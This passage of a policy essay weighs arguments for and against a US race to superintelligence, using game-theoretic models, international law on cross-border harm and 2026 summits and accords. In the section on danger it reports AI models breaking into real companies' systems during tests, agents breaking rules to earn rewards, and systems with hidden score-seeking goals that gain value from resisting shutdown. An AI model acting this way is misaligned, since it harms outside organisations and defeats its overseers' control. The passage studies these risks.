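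The strongest argument from responsibility is that superintelligence is coming whatever the United States does, and whoever has it first will be able to dictate to everyone else. On this view, a democracy with a comfortable lead would build it more carefully than a dictatorship in a hurry, and could then make everyone follow safety rules. A great power that stood aside would leave the world with a worse ruler and a higher chance of disaster, so its responsibility for order permits, and perhaps requires, it to race.

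Few people hold this whole argument, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds the part about inevitability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for building it is simple and authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. He wants democracies to use AI for their defence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he excludes uses "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries" and counts mass surveillance among the dangerous tools. He also opposes an unregulated race, and argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block models that fail safety tests.

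American officials have mostly talked about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes several of them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and said it was pursuing "global AI dominance". In September 2026 the President wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

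None of these statements includes a claim of duty to the rest of the world. The closest is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech the White House science adviser gave in New Delhi. He offered other countries American chips, models, loans and Peace Corps volunteers, and said that AI could benefit "all mankind". But he presented this as a partnership among independent nations, and said the administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI because governance "must be local". Local rules can greatly influence how people in Kenya use an American model, but they can't control one that escapes from a data centre in Texas.

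The full claim that responsibility for order permits the risk comes more from essayists than from the government that would take it. Truman, by contrast, called himself a trustee. A government that claims only dominance can still argue self-defence, but it can't justify the risk by a responsibility it doesn't accept.

The case for racing also depends on a particular forecast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three views. On the "dominance" view, the first owner of superintelligence will gain overwhelming power. On the "extinction" view, progress will be just as fast but humans will lose control. On the "replacement" view, AI will do much of people's work without overturning the balance of power. Racing makes sense mainly on the dominance view, which requires AI that can defeat every army in the world and still obeys its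 owner. A state could bear losing a race to build weaker AI, and winning would not help it if the AI were uncontrollable.

### Is there a race, and could anyone stop it?

Companies are certainly competing. Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. It is much less clear that China's government is racing towards superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a state as racing if its decisions about frontier AI aim mainly to reach AGI first. They thought no such race was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many leading models for anyone to download.

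Rendall and colleagues took much the same view of China in October 2026. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that Washington had let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be unusual in an arms race.

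Some evidence suggests that China is racing. The head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though the state may not share that plan. A secret state programme would also leave little public evidence, and Rendall and colleagues say they are judging only China's public behaviour. The first Soviet atomic bomb surprised most of Washington, so the lack of a visible race should reassure people only a little.

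Aschenbrenner did not say that China was racing in 2024 either. He predicted that its leaders would "wake up" once they saw AI automating programmers' work and companies building trillion-dollar computing clusters, developments that were in large part American.

His argument that nobody could stop a race was stronger than his evidence that one existed. He argued that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a side that cheated could gain everything, and both sides know it. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

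Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and that inspection and penalties could make cheating on an AI treaty harder and less attractive. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. But they and Rendall concede that better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware.

A treaty might therefore delay the technology without stopping it for good. Suppose that better algorithms make training six times as efficient every year, and that companies also triple the computing power they use. Effective computing power would then grow 18-fold each year. If a treaty froze computing power but let algorithms keep improving, progress that would have taken five years would take about eight. That three-year delay is longer than the "healthy lead" that Aschenbrenner hoped to win by racing,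 and both countries could use it for safety research.

The belief that nobody can stop the race is partly self-fulfilling. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the heads of AI companies are "desperate" for someone to defuse the race but generally don't believe anyone can.

### How large is the danger?

The main worry is that developers will lose control of an AI that has the wrong goals. As Rendall and colleagues explain, training rewards a system for what it does without revealing why. A system whose goal is to help and one whose only goal is a high score may behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Whatever a system's goals, gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve them. Amodei thinks that pessimists have mistaken this abstract argument for a proof, and that real models are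 messier than the single-minded planners it describes. He may be right, but an argument that falls well short of proof can still justify worrying about a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

That figure is roughly the median answer when surveys ask AI researchers about extinction, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was much vaguer in an old interview quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, putting the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

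These numbers are opinions because there are no past superintelligences to study, whereas the US Forest Service could count how many of its fires escaped. The large survey also dates from 2023, when its respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade, which would leave less time to make AI safe.

Some evidence about control comes from accidents. In the summer of 2026, AI models from several American companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such cases. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, and the models discounted signs that their targets were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. Rendall and colleagues cite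 reports on another hacking incident, involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards.

The companies had meant to contain these models and failed because of an ordinary human mistake, a wrongly configured test. The models were far from taking over the world, but the same mistake with a system much better at hacking would have done much more damage.

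### Would the leader be safer?

All these accidents happened at American companies, although the argument for American leadership is that the United States is more careful. This doesn't show that Chinese companies are safer, since outsiders know about the American accidents largely because the companies disclosed them. A government that punished bad news might never learn of accidents in its own country. Openness about accidents is probably the best reason to expect a democracy to handle AI more safely.

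Racing reduces that advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives, so they learn less about how to control it. Fear of spies also makes companies more secretive. A test that finds a dangerous flaw is of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind.

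Aschenbrenner would answer that this is why the lead must be long. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses the time to work on safety, and a government that fears its rival enough will want to keep its lead instead. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

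The record of the United States since 2024 is mixed at best. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate about computing and energy than about politics. The government has not followed his proposal to take over the leading laboratories, and it loosened export controls. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what humans want. In New Delhi, Kratsios dismissed policies that focus on "safety and speculative risks". The administration's voluntary accord with AI companies, signed that September, is some evidence that it has changed its mind.

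Theft could also destroy the lead. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, or even the finished models. If that is still true, the United States also speeds up the Chinese programme by racing. China could then run an American model without the precautions its makers had planned, and the United States would have increased the risk it was racing to reduce.

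### Would American leadership preserve order?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach "complete dominance", which would end the balance of power that great powers are supposed to preserve. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy, in which no state has authority over the rest, to hierarchy. A state can't justify this change by appealing to a duty to preserve the balance, even though a hierarchy might be peaceful and well run.

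A natural reply is that somebody will dominate anyway, so it had better be a democracy. Aschenbrenner made this argument, saying he trusted democracy because he did not know what the right values were and wanted institutions that could correct their mistakes. But this argument is about how Americans govern themselves. People in other countries can't vote in American elections, and once the United States had overwhelming power, they would have no way to make it keep its promise of non-interference. Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could also suit a would-be dictator at home, so American voters might lose their control too.

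Pursuing dominance would also be dangerous, because a state that expects to fall permanently under a rival's control has a reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. China has nuclear weapons and claims Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. If a country's leaders believed, even mistakenly, that AI could find all their submarines, they might be quicker to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start a nuclear war over a rival's computer research, which looks harmless from outside. They think war would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

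The winner might also not dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A state would have to prevent theft and sabotage for years to gain a large enough lead.

The argument for racing is weak if a small lead brings either complete power or only modest advantages. The prospect of complete power gives rivals strong reason to fight before they lose, so the race is likely to cause a war. If only modest advantages are at stake, coming second is tolerable and not worth risking extinction to avoid. The argument is strongest in between, where dominance is possible but comes gradually enough that the rival does not notice in time.

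Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a different way to prevent dominance: threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to achieve it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". It would at least preserve a balance and slow everyone down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat would be to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country. They are unsure whether this would be more or less dangerous than a race.

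### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Each state might gain by racing even if racing is bad for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the problem as a game between two states. The scores below show how good each outcome is for one of them. Only the order of the scores matters, and they are lower where the paper's arguments count against racing.

| Outcome for the state | As advocates of racing see it | With the risks of a race included | With dominance in doubt as well |
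| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the advocates' scores, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but if both race, each scores 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that on the final scores racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only if a dominant strategy must do better in every case. Racing still never does worse than holding back: both score 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Their case therefore also requires either that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, which they argue for, or that a shared catastrophe would be worse than the rival's victory, which they mention as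 a possibility.

Roussel and colleagues build the second idea into a fuller model. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on the surveys. A state that pauses carries no such risk but is slower. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. *W*, between 0 and 1, is how much more the winner gets than the loser, so a state that loses without a catastrophe gets 1 − *W*. The parameter *σ* measures how far luck can outweigh a lead.

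Suppose two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and *σ* is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to about 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those victories end in catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), and pausing is worth 0.5. The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6, so a state that thinks catastrophe is worse than that does better to pause if its rival also pauses. If *C* is above 8.9, it does better to pause even if its rival races.

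Their formulas give these thresholds for equally matched states:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Luck (*σ*) | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Above the higher one, both pause, which they call "Safe Harmony". Between the two, each state will pause if it believes the other will, which they call "Trust". Both thresholds are surprisingly low for an event that might include extinction. A mutual pause becomes stable if governments think catastrophe is only a few times as bad as victory is good, even if they have no concern for foreigners.

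A lead can give the two states different incentives. If one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, and *C* is 3, with *W* still at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. But the rival does best to race, because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 10 per cent to 33 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If the states were equal and *C* were the same, both could pause. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead makes the leader more willing to be careful, but it also suggests that the lead makes the rival more reckless.

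The model may make a pause look better than it is. It assumes that somebody always builds superintelligence, even if both states pause, and that building it after a pause carries no risk. A real pause might end without anyone having found a safe method. The model also includes only two states, each of which chooses once and acts as a single person. In reality, a president facing an election may value victory differently from a country that has to live with the results.

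Roussel and colleagues admit there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but think the room is growing because governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Most of their evidence for this is from 2023 and 2024, such as the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, but by February 2026 Kratsios was praising the summits for moving on from safety. Public opinion is better evidence for their view. In polling published in 2025, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone could show it was safe and controllable.

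These three papers don't provide independent support for one another, because Dung is an author of all of them. Two authors of the moratorium paper also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Advocates of racing have interests too, especially those who run AI companies. Readers can check either side's algebra, but should be more careful about the numbers each side chooses to put into it.

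### A numerical test

The question of responsibility needs a different calculation, which counts harm to everybody. As with any new danger, going first reduces the chance of catastrophe only if *a* is less than *r* × *b*. Here *a* is the risk if the state goes first, *r* is the chance that a rival builds even if the state holds back, and *b* is the risk if the rival builds alone. In a race, *a* also includes any danger from rivals who race in response.

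Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 8 per cent and *b* is 12 per cent, so the state is more careful than its rival. If *r* is 0.5, holding back leaves a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, and racing raises it to 8 per cent. If *r* is 0.8, holding back leaves a 9.6 per cent chance, and racing lowers it to 8 per cent. The threshold for *r* is *a* divided by *b*, which here is two-thirds. Because the threshold depends only on this ratio, people who disagree about the overall size of the danger could still agree about the test. But they would need to know how much safer the state is than its rival, and the surveys give only a single risk for AI in general.

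So far the test ignores the harm that a rival could do by winning. Aschenbrenner would rightly object that this leaves out most of his case. Suppose the rival's dominance is a tenth as bad as catastrophe and racing always prevents it. If the state holds back and *r* is 0.5, there is a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 44 per cent chance that the rival safely dominates the world. The expected harm, in hundredths of a catastrophe, is 6 + 4.4, or 10.4. The expected harm from racing is 8, so racing now passes the test. It passes at *r* = 0.5 even if the rival's dominance is only a twentieth as bad as catastrophe.

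The racing state counts its own dominance as harmless, but someone in Brazil or Indonesia may see little difference between American and Chinese supremacy. If catastrophe is a harm of 100 and either country's supremacy is a harm of 10, the expected harm from American racing includes 8 from the risk of catastrophe and another 9.2 from the 92 per cent chance of safe American dominance.

| Whose valuation | Harm if the state races | Harm if it holds back, *r* = 0.5 | Harm if it holds back, *r* = 0.8 |
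| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts catastrophe only | 8.0 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Racing state: only the rival's dominance is bad | 8.0 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Outsider: either state's dominance is equally bad | 17.2 | 10.4 | 16.6 |

The racing state should race in both cases if we use its own valuation, but hold back in both if we use the outsider's. The state and the outsider agree about every probability in the table and disagree only about how bad it is to live under each power.

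Some outsiders, including many people in Taiwan or Poland, would much prefer American dominance to the rival's. If someone thinks American dominance is half as bad, racing fails at *r* = 0.5 and passes at *r* = 0.8, as it does when only catastrophe counts. Still, a state that claims to act for the whole world can't simply use its own column. It would need to find out what people in other countries think, and the United States has told them that it rejects global governance of AI.

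The people building transformative AI may have unusual values even by the standards of their own country. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. However many people at these companies hold that view, the public has no reason to let the companies decide how much weight to give a catastrophe.

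The other disputed number is *r*, which a state partly determines by its own conduct. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then arms in response. Suppose that China would build superintelligence with a probability of 0.9 if the United States raced, but only 0.5 if it held back. An American official who sees China speeding up in response to American projects may use 0.9 for *r* and conclude that racing is safer, since 0.9 × 12 is 10.8. But *r* is the probability that China would build superintelligence if the United States held back, which is 0.5, so racing fails the test when only catastrophe is counted.

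A state that holds back could still offer inspections, restrict chip sales, protect its laboratories from theft or share methods for keeping AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some of these steps would lower *r* and others would lower *b*. Even if *r* stays at 0.8, extra time and shared research might cut the danger of the rival's version from 12 per cent to 9. Holding back would then carry a 7.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 8 per cent from racing.

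Different numbers can also favour racing. If a careless rival had a 20 per cent chance of disaster, racing would pass even at *r* = 0.5. Some governments might build no matter what they were offered not to, as Stalin probably would have built the hydrogen bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, but they don't think any rival is that certain. The American government has not yet tested this with China by proposing a mutual halt that both sides could check.

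## Limits that responsibility would place on frontier AI

A government can be determined to stay in the AI race and still accept limits on how it builds AI. The constraint claim is that responsibility for world order forbids creating new dangers, or permits it only within limits that the states exposed to those dangers could accept. For AI, those limits have to be clear enough for companies to follow and for outsiders to check. "Stop AI" is not clear enough, partly because much of AI can no longer be stopped.

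### What already exists and what does not yet

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can keep running the model, and no government can recall every copy. Discoveries are just as hard to take back. At a meeting with AI companies at the start of December 2026, officials discussed the companies' recent findings about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The officials repeated the government's view that the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If that view is wrong, people will still know how to break the weak codes even after governments replace them.

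These dangers exist whatever a government does next. It can respond by repairing vulnerable software, protecting hospitals and power grids, and helping countries that can't afford to do the same, none of which requires permission to endanger anyone.

A model that a company runs only on its own computers is a less settled inheritance, because the company can switch it off. The next system, more capable than any now running, is a new danger until somebody trains it. Between these lie several decisions that governments and companies tend to run together:

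| Act | Danger that would remain without it | What the constraint claim implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing software that existing models can break into | all of it | the state should do it |
| Running an existing model on the company's own computers | most of it, from similar models elsewhere | permitted, with monitoring |
| Connecting an existing model to the open internet with freedom to act | some of it | permitted after tests of how well the company can contain it |
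| Publishing an existing model's weights | some of it, but nobody can undo publication | permitted only after outside testing |
| Training a much more capable general model | only what a rival would create | forbidden, or permitted within limits the exposed states could accept |

New AI risks can quickly become existing ones. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. A government that lets a company train a dangerous model in the spring could describe it by autumn as a fact of life it has to manage, much as Truman spoke of the bomb having "come to" the United States. But other countries would have inherited the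 model from the country that built it, which would therefore owe them more help in dealing with it.

### Whether defence requires the next system

Supporters of racing have a serious objection to this division. Attackers will soon have models as good as today's best, and each generation is better at finding flaws in software. Defenders have to find those flaws first. On this argument, a country that stops at today's models will eventually be unable to protect itself, so it has to create the new danger in order to manage the one it inherited.

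The argument that defence requires more advanced AI depends on where attackers get their models. Suppose they steal or copy the leading companies' models nine months after those are built, and the leaders are now at level 10. If the leaders stop there, attackers reach level 10 nine months later and get no further. If the leaders go on to level 11 for defence, attackers reach it nine months later and the defenders then want level 12, so the leaders are producing the threat they are defending against. Defence requires level 11 only if someone else would reach it without them, so the argument depends on how likely a rival is to build it if the state holds back.

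Defenders may need more than a model equal to the attacker's, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to find them all. In this example defenders also have a nine-month start, and they can usually read their own source code, which attackers often can't. A better model also does little for a hospital that has not installed last year's patches. In a June 2026 executive order that Tanner and colleagues describe, President Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearing house where companies and operators of vital services can coordinate scanning and patching. Such work makes existing models more useful to defenders without requiring a new one.

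Where a rival is close to a breakthrough, the constraint claim can allow a system for defence, but the system should be narrow. Developers could train it to find and repair flaws without giving it the general ability to plan and act in the world, and they could restrict who uses it. Even this would be risky, because a tool that finds flaws also helps people exploit them. The government should also let defenders in other countries use the system. If it builds a system to protect everyone but keeps it for its own intelligence agencies, other countries will reasonably suspect it had a different purpose.

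### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

International law already has a version of the constraint claim, and it binds every state, not only great powers. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible to the United States for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors whose ships had struck mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

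The Court explained the duty further in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), in which Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two large mills on their border river. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes proper care does not breach it even if damage occurs. Where a project may do significant harm across a border, proper care includes assessing the likely effects before work begins and monitoring them afterwards.

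A treaty also required Uruguay to notify Argentina and negotiate. The Court found that Uruguay had broken this duty by authorising the mills too early, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. It treated the finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill that a company had already built stayed open.

In a unanimous advisory opinion to the General Assembly in July 2025, the Court held that the duty to prevent significant harm also covers the climate, even though the damage comes from many countries' combined emissions. States owe this duty to the whole international community, so a country can complain of a breach without showing that it has suffered special damage. The standard of care is stringent and includes regulating private companies. It is higher for states with greater means, so a powerful state has heavier duties of care than a weak one, which is the opposite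 of the licence claim's conclusion.

Much of this applies to AI, because the danger crosses borders, private companies create it, and governments have had warning. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The danger doesn't have to be probable, since the UN International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm define the relevant risks to include a low probability of disastrous harm.

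The extension is still disputed. Those articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A pandemic from an AI-designed virus would count, and a failed power grid probably would, but stolen data or a manipulated election might not. The 1949 judgment is broader because it concerned the rights of states in general, but governments disagree about whether it applies to computers. Several European governments treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding law, while the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) on cyber operations concludes that a state must act to stop a harmful operation it knows about. It also rejects, though not unanimously, a general duty to take precautions beforehand, which is the duty that would matter most for AI.

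A government that lets companies train very dangerous systems without any assessment, supervision or warning to other countries would have difficulty showing due diligence if a serious and foreseeable physical disaster followed abroad. The due diligence rule doesn't clearly forbid the training itself. Other countries also could not easily take the matter to court, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. But the General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion, as India wanted it to do about the Pacific tests in 1954. An opinion on AI would not bind anyone, but it would settle some of the arguments about what counts as due diligence.

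### What states outside the race asked for in 2026

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's report. That leaves about a tenth for the roughly four-fifths of humanity who live elsewhere. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

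The most specific demands came on 21 September, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers of 20 countries signed that version, among them Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as did the President of the European Commission. They made three demands:

1. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
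2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The signatories did not ask for a halt or for a vote on each new model. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, went much further in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He asked every country to require licences before development as well as release, to stop work on AI that improves itself, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

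The 20 countries have about half a billion people, or 6 per cent of the world's population, so they can't claim to speak for everyone outside the race. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, nor had the United States or China.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came closer to stating the constraint claim. He told the General Assembly that states with AI technology must bear greater responsibility, and that even Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared existential risk (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice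 in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He suggested that governments begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to continue this work.

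Many of these countries also want more AI. Organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most others put safety first. According to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, linked capacity to safety, arguing that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

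President Macron of France took the wish for independence further. He told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model. This would give more countries a share in the technology, but it would also create another frontier system, and nobody could recall its weights once they were released. A critic of American or Chinese racing therefore has to ask the same questions about this model.

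France hosted the next declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with any power presenting itself as the world's guardian. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and said they would publish non-sensitive findings. They also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country whose government has decided not to set any binding ones.

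### What the leading powers accepted

On 22 September, the day after the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models appeared, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to ask the Security Council for close to the opposite the next day. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, had asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, although he had previously called substantially slowing AI untenable. Trump responded to such fears by calling the existential threat a "hoax", but he also told the Assembly that the United States would go on leading the world in AI "safely and responsibly", as Xinhua paraphrased him in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). So even a government that rejects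 outside control has accepted that responsibility involves safety.

A week later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which officials now list as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

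- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. In December the companies agreed that each would form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

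These are improvements, particularly the monitoring during training, which is when a new danger begins. But each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Unlike the Forest Service's burn plan, with its humidity limit, the accord sets no figure at which a company must stop training, and people outside the United States have no part in it. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

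China says more about international cooperation. Its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe the organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, as a platform for cooperating on innovation. It would give other countries more access to AI and China more influence over them, but it does not limit what China builds.

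Since 2023, China's domestic rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public any AI service that could influence opinion, though the assessments deal mostly with the content of the service's answers. In November the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. It is not yet clear whether those standards will cover loss of control during training.

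| What the September signatories asked for | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory testing and independent evaluation | voluntary, with auditors that the companies hire | mandatory assessment of some public services, mostly of content |
| Common standards and shared incident reports | companies will meet to agree on standards | national standards promised |
| An international institution that can verify | rejected | has proposed its own organisation, for cooperation on innovation |

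### Restraint that depends on the rival

The most common objection to limits is that they reward whoever ignores them. If a careful state slows down, a careless one will develop more advanced AI first. Guterres largely accepts this objection. He said in September that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

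The larger limits should therefore be conditional. A state can offer to stop training beyond a certain size if its rival does the same and both admit inspectors. Making the offer requires almost no sacrifice, since the state can keep working until it gets a reply. The state would be more convincing if it stopped first and held back only as long as its rival did, but it would sacrifice more. Kennedy took this second approach to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

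A rough calculation shows when the first step is worth taking. Suppose that racing carries an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe and a verified mutual halt carries 3 per cent, because someone may cheat. The state halts for six months, and if the rival refuses to join, it resumes in more of a hurry, with a 9 per cent risk. The step reduces the risk if 3*p* + 9(1 − *p*) is less than 8, where *p* is the chance that the rival joins, so *p* must be above one in six. Now suppose that the lost months also make a safe victory for the rival 10 percentage points more likely, and that the state considers such a victory a tenth as bad as catastrophe. A refusal is then as bad as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and *p* must be above about 29 per cent. So a government could doubt that its rival would join and still have good reason to halt first.

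China might refuse, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the American president did not want to cooperate either. If a rival refuses a fair and verifiable offer, a duty to preserve the balance of power can justify matching that rival, but this permits less than advocates of dominance want.

Some limits should apply whatever a rival does, because they barely weaken a state's position. Competition doesn't excuse a state that refuses them. For example, a company can keep dangerous tests off the open internet regardless of what China does. Its government can warn another country when a model has broken into computers there, and can share the fix.

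### Consultation without a veto

Another objection is that requiring consent from everyone exposed to a new danger would let any government block any technology. A government could demand a loan before allowing an AI system that might cure cancer.
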